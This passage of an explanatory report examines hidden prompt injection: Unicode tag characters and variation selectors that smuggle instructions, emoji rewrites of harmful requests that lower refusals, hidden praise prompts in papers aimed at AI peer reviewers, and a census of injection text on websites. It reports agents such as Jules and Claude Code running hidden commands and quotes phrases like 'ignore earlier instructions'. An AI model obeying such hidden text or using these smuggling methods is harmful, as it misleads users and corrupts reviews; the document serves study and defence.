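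Google's view has some merit in the calendar case. The false organiser does no damage until somebody believes it, and a fraudster could put the same lie in a visible invitation. But the recipient could judge a visible lie, whereas with tag characters the assistant reports something different from what the calendar shows, and the recipient has little reason to suspect the assistant. Filtering out the characters would prevent that mismatch, though not fraud in general.

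The argument is much weaker for agents that act by themselves. A month before FireTail's report, Rehberger published a test of Jules, Google's programming agent, in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. He hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, which describes a problem or task in a software project. Jules read the issue, added an unwanted function to the code as instructed, and compiled and ran it. Its plan was approved automatically, so nobody had to be deceived.

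Google had taken a different view earlier. Rehberger first reported that Gemini could follow tag characters in February 2024, and he says that Google accepted this as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Gemini models at the time were not very good at reading the hidden text, but from Gemini 2.5 onwards they frequently followed it, so the bug became more serious while it remained unfixed.

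In late 2025 he found the same behaviour in Antigravity, Google's new code editor, and judged Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading invisible instructions. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded!* reports that this time Google published a list of known issues and said its team was working on fixes. Google was more receptive than it had been to FireTail, although its response covered several flaws in one product.

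Other companies have dealt with the problem one product at a time. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed its programming agent Amp, which could run on models that read tags. FireTail had listed Claude among the assistants that resisted, but in early 2026 Rehberger, with automatic approval for commands switched on, got Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to run a command hidden in a file meant to give it a new skill. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He could not tell whether the change was deliberate, and the claude.ai website still had no such protection for skill files.

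That month, Rehberger still named Gemini among the models that read tag characters. In April, Gavish wrote that Google reproduces and catalogues publicly disclosed attacks, and can quickly block new ones with rules that match text patterns. Such a rule could easily catch tag characters, but Gavish did not mention them or say whether Google had reconsidered its answer to FireTail.

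## Emoji as carriers and as code words

Security reports use the phrase "emoji attack" for three things. Invisible characters attached to an emoji can carry a message. Visible emoji can stand for words, as when someone invites a friend to dinner by sending a pizza and a clock. Emoji inserted into a text can also disrupt how a safety filter splits it into tokens. Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) found in *Emoji Attack* that several filter models were unreliable on such text.

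### A byte behind a smiley

Many characters have more than one acceptable shape. The stroke through a not-equals sign can be upright or slanted, and a heart can be a plain black symbol or a red picture. Writers can request one of these shapes with an invisible character called a variation selector. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort linguists' text collections, explains that selector 15 requests the plain version of an emoji and selector 16 requests the colour version. Other selectors choose between forms of a Chinese character or a mathematical symbol.

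According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, a pairing of a character and a variation selector is valid only if it appears in the Consortium's published lists. If a program encounters any other pairing, or one it can't display, it should show the first character as usual and leave the selector invisible. An old phone can then show a message that uses newer pairings without displaying error symbols.

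This tolerance leaves room for hidden data, as Butler (2025) pointed out that February in *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji*. A Hacker News commenter had suggested that zero-width joiners could hide unlimited data in one emoji. Butler found a simpler way, using Unicode's 256 variation selectors. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one value, and a row of n selectors can represent any n bytes. Computers store all text, pictures and programs as bytes, so the row can hold any of them. The word "hello" takes five selectors, whereas the zero-width code in Graves's experiment would need 40 characters.

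Butler writes that any character can carry the selectors and that emoji are just more fun. Embrace The Red also found that an emoji was not needed. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious emoji could miss the same data attached to an ordinary letter.

Butler calls the technique an abuse of Unicode. He foresaw that people might use it to get data past a human moderator, or to trace leaks by marking each copy of a confidential message differently. The marks survive most copying and pasting because software is supposed to preserve selectors it doesn't understand.

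When Butler wrote, the Unicode standard did not specifically address several variation selectors in a row. Other organisations then proposed using selectors to store invisible metadata in plain text, which prompted the Unicode Consortium to clarify the rules. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed that only one selector after a suitable character should count. Software would show any extra selector as a missing character, often drawn as an empty box, and would treat tag characters outside a valid flag emoji the same way. They gave prompt injection as one reason for the change.

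Unicode 18.0 came out in September 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026). The Unicode Consortium's draft release page, *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), listed new definitions and requirements for variation selectors. Even if the final wording follows the proposal closely, people won't see the boxes until the makers of browsers, phones and chat programs change how their products display text.

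### Having the data and obeying it

A model that receives hidden data may be unable to read it, or may read it without following the instructions in it. Butler found that tokenisers generally kept the selectors. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) found that some tokenisers turned more than 90% of the selectors into four tokens each. Five selectors spelling "hello" could therefore reach a model as about twenty tokens.

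Models mostly did nothing with the hidden messages, and Butler reports that they didn't seem to try decoding the data internally. Some succeeded when they could run code. Gemini 2 Flash solved one example in seven seconds, using a code-running service that Butler works on, and Claude solved another. The models had been given a puzzle to solve, so their success shows that they could recover a message but not that they would follow one found in a web page.

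Selectors are harder for models to read than tag characters, which correspond to particular letters. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that a model may need to be asked to decode selectors and other invisible codes, or given a tool to do so, though he expects models to handle them more reliably as they improve.

In January 2026, FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* tested whether assistants would obey such a message. The company started with Gemini, which had followed instructions written in tag characters in FireTail's earlier tests. Given a smiley with "hello" attached, Gemini detected the unusual characters but could not decode them. It identified the word when the testers directed it to the underlying bytes. After they explained the decoding rule, it carried out a hidden command to print a harmless phrase.

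Grok also complied, on a second attempt. Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude did not, although DeepSeek had followed instructions hidden in tag characters in FireTail's earlier test. FireTail did not report a success rate or explain why the four did not comply. They might have dropped the selectors before the text reached the model, failed to decode them, or decoded them and declined to comply.

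FireTail warns that human reviewers would see only a harmless emoji, but in its successful test the visible part of the prompt told Gemini how to decode the hidden characters. A reviewer would have missed the command but could have noticed the odd request to decode something. The user also made that request, so Gemini had some reason to think the user wanted it to follow the hidden text. The decoding hints in Graves's experiment raised the same doubt.

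FireTail makes a stronger point about records. If a company's log displays the emoji but not the code points behind it, an investigator may be unable to tell why an assistant acted as it did. FireTail has a commercial interest here because it sells software that inspects the full text of such logs, but the problem exists whichever product a company uses.

These tests use messages that a model has to decode. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* reports that invisible selectors can affect a model's behaviour even when they carry no readable message.

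### Visible emoji as code words

When emoji are used as words, the whole request is visible. Cui, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whether this makes models more likely to give harmful answers in *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, a paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. They had a language model use emoji to rewrite the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. Some emoji replaced sensitive words, and others made the request look playful. People then checked that the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

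Cui and colleagues tested seven models released in 2023 and 2024, repeating each experiment three times. GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The study reports the average grade and a harmfulness ratio, the percentage of answers graded 5. To find out what the emoji contributed, they also tested the rewritten requests with the emoji turned back into words, and again with the emoji deleted. The table gives the harmfulness ratios for English, rounded to whole percentages.

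| Model | Original request | With emoji | Emoji turned into words | Emoji deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 66 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 48 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 65 | 55 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 | 64 | 43 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 28 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 40 | 30 | 33 |

The original and emoji versions also differ in wording, so the large differences between the first two columns of figures can't be attributed to emoji alone. Comparing the emoji version with the one that turns the emoji into words is fairer. GPT-4o's ratio fell from 66% to 14% when words replaced the emoji, so the emoji account for most of its rise. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratio fell only from 65% to 55%, and most of its rise remained without any emoji. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Qwen model, the rewording seems to have mattered more than the emoji.

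A smaller test on 50 requests measured the two uses of emoji separately. Restoring the sensitive words while keeping the playful emoji lowered GPT-4o's ratio from 64% to 40% and Llama's from 28% to zero. Removing only the playful emoji changed the ratios by 0 to 14 points. Replacing sensitive words with emoji therefore usually had the larger effect.

Cui and colleagues also used Google Translate to translate the words of 50 emoji requests into Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, leaving the emoji unchanged. GPT-4o's ratio ranged from 36% in Russian to 76% in French, compared with 64% in English. Across all the models and the four translations, ratios ranged from 16% to 76%. The effect carried over to these languages unevenly, and with 50 requests, a single answer changes a ratio by two percentage points. The study gives no results for translations of the original requests, so it cannot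 show how much the emoji added in those languages. It also covered only languages with plenty of training text.

### A separate channel of meaning?

Cui and colleagues suggest that emoji give a model another way to receive the same meaning. On this account, the model understands a harmful request expressed with emoji, but its safety training is tied mainly to the words such requests usually contain.

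When asked to assess 100 requests with emoji in place of the sensitive words, GPT-4o recognised the harmful meaning in 87, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 81, the smaller Qwen model in 65 and Llama in 41. Misunderstanding the emoji therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's failure to refuse, but it may explain some of Llama's answers.

Next, they measured how the substitution affected the start of a refusal. With r standing for the token that would begin a refusal, they calculated

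log P(r | emoji request) − log P(r | original request).

A negative result means the emoji made that token less likely. The results were consistently negative for GPT-4o, Llama and the smaller Qwen model, which all refused every original request in this test but not every emoji version. A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. In one example, Llama began as though it would comply but supplied no detailed content.

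Tokenisation is one possible reason. The tokenisers of GPT-4o and Llama split over 97% of 1,393 single-character emoji into several fragments, which had little in common with the tokens for the corresponding words. In plots of the models' internal activity, the emoji requests also appeared separately from the originals. This fits the idea of a separate channel, but the plots did not include requests reworded in some other way, which might have been just as far from the originals. A separate channel also cannot explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly as many harmful answers when the emoji were replaced with words.

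The evidence from training data is weaker still. Cui and colleagues searched about 100,000 samples from C4, a public collection of web text, for the 61 emoji that appeared most often in their requests, and found 398 samples containing at least one. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each sample was toxic, and they report that about a third of the emoji appeared in toxic contexts, such as gambling, fraud and illegal downloads. They infer that this exposure may make a model more tolerant of harmful requests containing those emoji.

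With 398 samples spread over 61 emoji, the figures for many emoji must rest on a handful of pages. The study did not train models with and without those pages, or show that the seven models had learned from them. It also did not compare the emoji with ordinary words. Words for weapons and crimes presumably appear in plenty of unpleasant text too, yet the models refused nearly all the requests that used such words openly. Toxic contexts could explain how a model learned an emoji's criminal meaning, but not why it answers a request that uses the emoji after refusing one that uses the word. Cui and colleagues claim only a potential correlation. The word comparison and the refusal measurements make their separate-channel explanation plausible for GPT-4o, but the C4 search adds little support.

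### Hidden text or another language

Only the emoji with selectors attached involves hidden text. Its message reaches the software unseen, like the white line in the CV.

Visible emoji used as words are closer to a request written in Zulu than to hidden text. The request is on the screen, but safety training doesn't extend to this way of expressing it. Cui and colleagues place emoji between low-resource languages and codes such as Morse. People use emoji in everyday communication, as they use a language, but a harmful meaning may depend on an unusual combination of symbols, as in a code. Cui and colleagues think the risk could reach more users than with Zulu, because emoji are familiar almost everywhere. A filter that removed every emoji would damage many innocent messages.

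Emoji that disrupt a filter's tokenization fit neither description, because a person can see them and still read the words around them, whatever their language.

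## Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Journals and conferences normally ask other researchers to assess a paper before publishing it, a process called peer review. Some reviewers now hand this work to a chatbot. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah) cites an estimate that AI helped with at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. In July 2025, reporters found that some authors had been hiding instructions for these chatbots in their papers, using white text and tiny type as job applicants had done.

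### The July 2025 discovery

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The hidden text, one to three sentences long, told any AI tool to review the paper favourably. Some versions also told it to leave out the paper's faults or to recommend the paper for its novelty.

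A KAIST associate professor who co-wrote one of the papers called inserting the hidden text inappropriate, because it encouraged good reviews from AI tools that reviewers were not allowed to use. The professor said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST's press office said the university had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would write guidelines on AI. A Waseda professor defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences ban it.

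For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for the reported phrases on 7 July and found 18 papers, one more than the reporters had found. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the model to follow in its review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or among published papers.

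Lin treats 18 as a minimum because authors could have hidden text in the version they sent to reviewers and removed it before posting the paper. A search for known phrases would also miss prompts with different wording. Murray notes that the organisers of ICML 2025 found similar text in papers they had originally accepted. Many of the 18 prompts were nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another.

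### Whether the prompts worked

Finding the text did not show that it had influenced any review. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tried one of the prompts on two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to describe each paper's strengths and weaknesses and rate it from 1 to 10, five times with the white text and five times without. One paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. Every review still listed weaknesses, despite the hidden instruction not to highlight any.

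This small test could not show that the prompt worked. GPT-4o already rated these rejected papers so highly that their scores had little room to rise, so the prompt might still work on a harsher reviewer. Collu and colleagues then wrote their own, stronger prompts and tested them on 26 rejected papers. These prompts generally worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while earlier prompts had a weaker effect or none.

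Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested ten models on a much larger set of papers, 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024. He told each model that the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers. In one condition, he added a short text calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, and in another, a text with the opposite message. The table gives the percentage of ratings at "borderline accept" or better, which was 43% for human reviewers of the same papers. The last column gives the percentage of ratings that were not on the conference's scale.

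| Model | Nothing added | Favourable text | Unfavourable text | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
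| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |

The unfavourable text gives better evidence that models obeyed, because it made five of them go from accepting most papers to accepting none. The favourable text could not raise acceptance much for models that already accepted 94% or 99% of papers. It had the largest effect on GPT-5 mini, whose acceptance rate without hidden text was closest to the human rate. DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen barely reacted, but most of their ratings were numbers not on the scale, such as 4. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

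In his main experiment, Keuper put the added sentences, unhidden, directly before the paper in the message to the model, where they could look like part of the reviewer's own request. In a separate check, he found that ChatGPT's website read white and tiny text in a PDF but Gemini's did not.

Other studies of GPT-5 mini suggest that this placement mattered. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put hidden instructions inside 1,441 papers. They told the model to look hard for weaknesses and gave it a sample paper for each score to compare against. General requests for a good review raised ratings only modestly, but more specific instructions had larger effects. The placement, the demand for criticism and the sample papers could each help explain why the result differed from Keuper's.

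*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes an experiment closer to what a careless reviewer would do. Torrielli and his colleagues hid white text in 100 computer science papers and uploaded the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through the ordinary websites. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports that the papers dated from before November 2022 and that the experiment consisted of 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%.

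These averages cover five kinds of instruction, only two of which were meant to change the verdict. ChatGPT complied with requests for a glowing review in 93% of trials and for a harsh one in 53%, while Gemini complied in 86% and 79%. The other three kinds of instruction were to refuse to write a review, insert a marked phrase or send the user to a website.

The percentages measure how often the chatbots followed the hidden instructions, not how much the scores changed. Some of the glowing reviews would presumably have been favourable anyway, and the sentiment comparison Torrielli reports is with human reviews of the papers. The refusals, at 80% for ChatGPT and 90% for Gemini, are stronger evidence, because a chatbot asked for a review normally writes one. Gemini's results conflict with Keuper's finding that its website did not read white text. Google may have changed the product between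 the two tests, or the PDFs may have differed.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference. Each model reviewed every paper with and without a hidden request for a positive review. An altered font made the request look like a harmless notice to human readers. Of the papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the request, the share that reached 8 or more with it was 71% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67% for GPT-4o mini, but under 2% for GPT-5.4.

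The high percentages count only papers that a model scored below 8 when nothing was hidden. Gemini 3 Flash scored just 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers that low, although the conference had rejected about a quarter of the sample. The hidden request raised the scores of 63% of those low-scoring papers, or roughly 8% of all the papers. GPT-5.4 scored 96% of the same papers below 8 without the request, but the request raised the scores of only 0.4% of them. GPT-5 mini raised its scores for between 10% and 20% of its low-scoring papers, depending on the conference, which is much closer to Zhu and colleagues' result than to Keuper's.

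Two medical studies found large effects, with very different baselines. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of one urology paper, three of them with deliberate flaws. Three small, older models never recommended acceptance without the hidden text and nearly always did with it. The share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. The acceptance rate had plenty of room to rise because it started at zero, and the study repeated its tests on a single underlying paper.

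*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts. When a manuscript contained hidden text opposing a model's first recommendation, the recommendation changed in 84% of cases. However, the models had initially accepted between 82% and 98% of the manuscripts, so in 643 of the 720 tests the hidden text was meant to get a paper rejected. The other 77 tests resemble what a self-serving author would do, and in 58 of them (75%) the recommendation changed from rejection to acceptance. The study ran each condition only once per manuscript and model, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between answers.

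Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, report mostly "weak accept" verdicts on manipulated papers but give no scores for the clean versions. Models readily accept papers even without hidden text, so those verdicts cannot show what effect the hidden text had.

Some newer models resist hidden instructions better. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and research papers on a scale designed to keep ordinary scores near the middle. Hidden demands for full marks raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by nearly 20 points for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible of the newer models, with increases above 10 points on long papers in some conditions. Grading essays differs from peer review, though, and *Does AI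 Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 80% against proprietary models given manipulated papers.

The July 2025 prompts could therefore have worked on some of the chatbots reviewers were using, but many of those chatbots would have praised the papers anyway. The reviewer's request may also have mattered. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked for criticism, but in Choi and colleagues' tests, two of the three models still recommended acceptance every time despite a strict request. The language of the hidden text can matter too. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss found that instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese shifted scores, while Arabic ones hardly did.

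### Hidden text as a trap

The Waseda professor's defence assumes that reviewers are banned from using AI, that the hidden text cannot affect a reviewer who obeys the ban, and that the text is meant to test reviewers rather than to win a better score.

ICML 2025 banned AI in peer review, but many other venues did not. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals, in which 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. In July 2025 the publishers Elsevier and Cell Press banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed some use if reviewers disclosed it. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence supplied an AI-written review of every paper, without a score, alongside the human reviews, so hidden text in a paper sent there would reach a model that the organisers had chosen to use.

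Even where a ban exists, a reviewer's breach of it does not entitle the author to exploit that breach. The ICML 2025 organisers made this point in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They compared the author to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes.

Hidden instructions don't affect a reviewer who reads the displayed pages and writes the review unaided, but they can affect other honest reviewers. A reviewer who uses AI within the rules, perhaps to summarise a difficult section, may get a summary that leaves out the paper's faults. A reviewer who uses a screen reader may hear the instruction. Other authors can lose out if an inflated review helps a weaker paper take their place at the conference.

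The wording of the prompts is the weakest point in the defence that they were traps for reviewers who used AI. Lin argues that a genuine trap would use a neutral or obviously wrong instruction, such as one to review a completely different paper. All 18 prompts instead asked for something that would benefit the author. A favourable review is also poor evidence that a reviewer used AI, because people write favourable reviews too. To report the reviewer, the author would have to give up a good review that they could keep by saying nothing.

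Lin became more cautious about the authors' motives. The July 2025 version of Lin's article called the practice research misconduct and took the prompts' self-serving wording as a sign of intent to manipulate. The version published in 2026 calls it a "questionable research practice", a lesser category, and accepts that some authors may have copied the text naively. This is fairer to individual authors, but it does not support the claim that the prompts were traps for reviewers, since someone who copies a request for praise without thinking is not testing reviewers either.

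A different defence of hidden prompts concerns their effect on reviewers. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* presents an economic model in which AI reviews take little effort but are poor, and reviewers are tempted to rely on them entirely. If organisers catch hidden prompts at a moderate rate, only authors with weak papers risk using them, so a discovered prompt is evidence that the paper is weak. Reviewers then do some of the reading themselves. This benefit depends on organisers catching some of the prompts, so the model does not justify authors' use of them.

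### What conferences decided

Philosophy News quotes an author whose submission a major conference rejected before review because it contained a hidden prompt. The conference called this scientific misconduct, although its policies did not explicitly forbid hidden prompts. The author had added the prompt without consulting the paper's co-authors.

Under the ICML 2025 statement, hidden text is misconduct if it is meant to obtain a favourable review from a language model, but acceptable if it is meant to detect whether reviewers are using one. The statement does not limit this second use to organisers.

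ICLR's rule for its 2026 conference depends partly on the result. If an author hides a prompt and it leads to a positive AI-written review, the conference treats this as a form of collusion. Calling it collusion also puts some of the blame on the reviewer who supplied the AI review. But it could be difficult to prove that the prompt caused the positive review when models give such favorable reviews without one. ICML's test avoids this problem, as did the Connecticut judge's ruling.

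### Conferences that hid text themselves

ICML's organisers used hidden text themselves in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two reviewing policies. Policy A forbade any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy worked under Policy A.

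The organisers adapted a method from Rao and colleagues. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added hidden text to the PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models did so more than 80% of the time.

A match is strong evidence because a reviewer working unaided has no reason to use those two phrases. Any particular pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of selection. An accidental match is somewhat likelier, since a review may contain several phrases from the dictionary. If it contained ten, the chance that both selected phrases were among them would be

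(10 × 9) / (170,000 × 169,999) ≈ 3 in a billion.

Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews written under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, partly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and only mentioned it.

The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. These papers were linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing in connection with their own submissions. The rejections therefore also penalised any co-authors who had not broken the rule. The true rate of violations is probably well above 1%, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste the answer.

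NeurIPS also used hidden instructions in 2026, and they misled a reviewer despite the assumption that honest reviewers would be unaffected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files when reviewing, which can make hidden text visible. He found an instruction in a paper, assumed that its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding another instruction in a second paper and seeing researchers discuss them online. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who did not ask could have made the same mistake without correcting it.

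Auer also objects that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey who found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, calls such prompts a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, says that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge of how it was received, but the number of violations at ICML supports his claim that the method can work.

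### Intent or authority

The organisers used the same technique as the authors in the July 2025 case, so hiding text is not by itself an attack. Intent explains most of the difference. A model that obeys the ICML text adds two odd phrases to the review, which should not change the paper's score, whereas a model that obeys a request for praise benefits the author. An organiser who hid text to raise a favoured paper's score would also be corrupting the review, whatever their authority.

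However, a check for AI use can be unfair even when the person running it means well. Collu and colleagues describe an honest author who hides a neutral marker to prove that a reviewer used AI, which the ICML 2025 statement seems to permit. But such an author may not know which policy the reviewer is working under, and has a reason to report hostile AI reviews and keep quiet about favourable ones. ICML's organisers knew which reviewers had agreed to Policy A, applied the same test to all their reviews and checked the results before punishing anyone. Authority matters here because it gives whoever hides the marker this information and the duty to use it evenly.

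Torrielli doubts that models can ever separate hidden instructions that mark reviews from those that manipulate them, arguing that a channel reliable enough for the first use must also be reliable enough for the second. The 2026 results suggest this is too strong. Most leading models followed ICML's request to include two harmless phrases, while the newer models that Wanjura and colleagues tested mostly ignored demands for full marks. The tasks and documents differed, so the comparison is indirect, but the pattern resembles Howard's quiz, in which both assistants solved a hidden algebra problem and ignored stranger hidden requests. A model that resists obvious attempts to change its verdict may still accept a small, innocent-looking addition to its task.

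## Hidden instructions found on websites and in email

The Connecticut judge could sanction the plaintiff simply because the white text was in his filings, but a company that wants an AI agent to handle its invoices also needs to know how often models follow such text and whether anyone has lost money. There is much less evidence on these two questions than on the presence of hidden text. A model may not obey an instruction found on a website, and tests of whether models obey such instructions don't show whether anyone has been harmed.

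### A count of the public web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), looking for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore earlier instructions". They added about 3,300 matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet servers directly and so reach some that no web page links to.

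A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers labelled similar matches in groups and read the rest individually, keeping those that functioned as instructions to a model. Of 31,206 matches, they kept 15,387, which came from 11,722 pages on 2,042 hosts.

Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the other two sources supplied only pages that already contained a suspicious phrase. In Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They call this widespread, which is fair as a description of the total, but an assistant browsing ordinary pages would rarely come across one. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply outside the top 100,000, although job boards, shops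 and web hosts had higher rates even among popular sites.

Only 54 wordings accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Another, a request for the model to repeat a fixed text endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts, and 1,017 hosts sent an instruction in a server header called X-LLM. These are probably the same hosts, so one operator or one piece of shared software may account for half the hosts in the collection.

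### Where the instructions were

About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. Most of these, 10,779, were in places that browsers don't display: 7,887 in server headers, 1,996 in structured data for search engines, and the rest in programmers' comments and page metadata.

The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, which Khodayari and colleagues loaded in a browser in January 2026 to see what a visitor would see. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. Another 1,583 had gone, and 86 were on pages that would not load. The most common ways of hiding the text were these:

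| Method | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 |
| Another element covering the text | 1,860 |
| Position outside the visible window | 1,802 |
| Extremely small type | 1,358 |
| An element one pixel or less in width or height | 851 |

The figures add up to far more than 2,703 because many authors combined several methods. The study's tests for contrast and position are broad, so some of the text may have been readable. This makes little difference to the overall result, because even if people could read half of the 2,703, about 79% of all the instructions would still be invisible.

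### Who wrote them, and what for

In the Common Crawl data, 81% of the instructions came from site operators. People who post listings on someone else's site, such as job advertisements, wrote another 18%. Ordinary users wrote only 220 instructions, under 2%, in comments or forum posts. Strangers planting text on a respectable page, as in the scenarios Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, are therefore rare in this collection. However, the archive contains little social media, where strangers can post most easily.

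Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions by purpose. One instruction can count under more than one heading.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
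| Obtaining secrets | 13 | 10 |

The study classes disrupting, promoting and searching for secrets as offensive, and protecting and detecting AI visitors as defensive. Nearly all the disruptive instructions were for useless output, such as random numbers, gibberish or one word repeated millions of times. Only 157 contained commands to delete files, wipe databases or do something similar. Of the promotional instructions, 1,040 contained praise for a product or page, 542 were orders to cite the page as an authority, and 502 were requests for a positive review.

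Much of the disruption may not deserve the label "offensive". A site owner who tells visiting software to return random numbers may well be trying to spoil the data of a company that copies the site without permission. The study itself classes one such instruction as data protection. That example also includes a mock contract under which anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Khodayari and colleagues also name crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk, as the main targets across all the instructions they collected. Unit 42 puts instructions of this sort in its lowest severity class, which it describes as playful, protective or non-malicious.

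### Instructions as a fence

Site owners could already use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that crawlers should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary, and AI agents do not consistently respect it. By putting an instruction in the page, a site owner can address the model directly.

Requests to leave personal information alone appeared on 1,501 hosts, many of them presumably small sites. Copyright notices addressed to AI were almost as numerous but appeared on only 357 hosts, which Khodayari and colleagues take as a sign of larger publishers.

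Other site owners wanted to find out whether their visitors were AIs. Most of their instructions, 2,499, told an AI to include a particular word or phrase in whatever it submitted. These appeared in application forms, forums, support chats and account sign-ups, and work like the phrases that ICML's organisers hid in papers. Another 598 invited the AI to do something a person would have no reason to do, such as contacting a particular address, which would reveal that the visitor was an AI.

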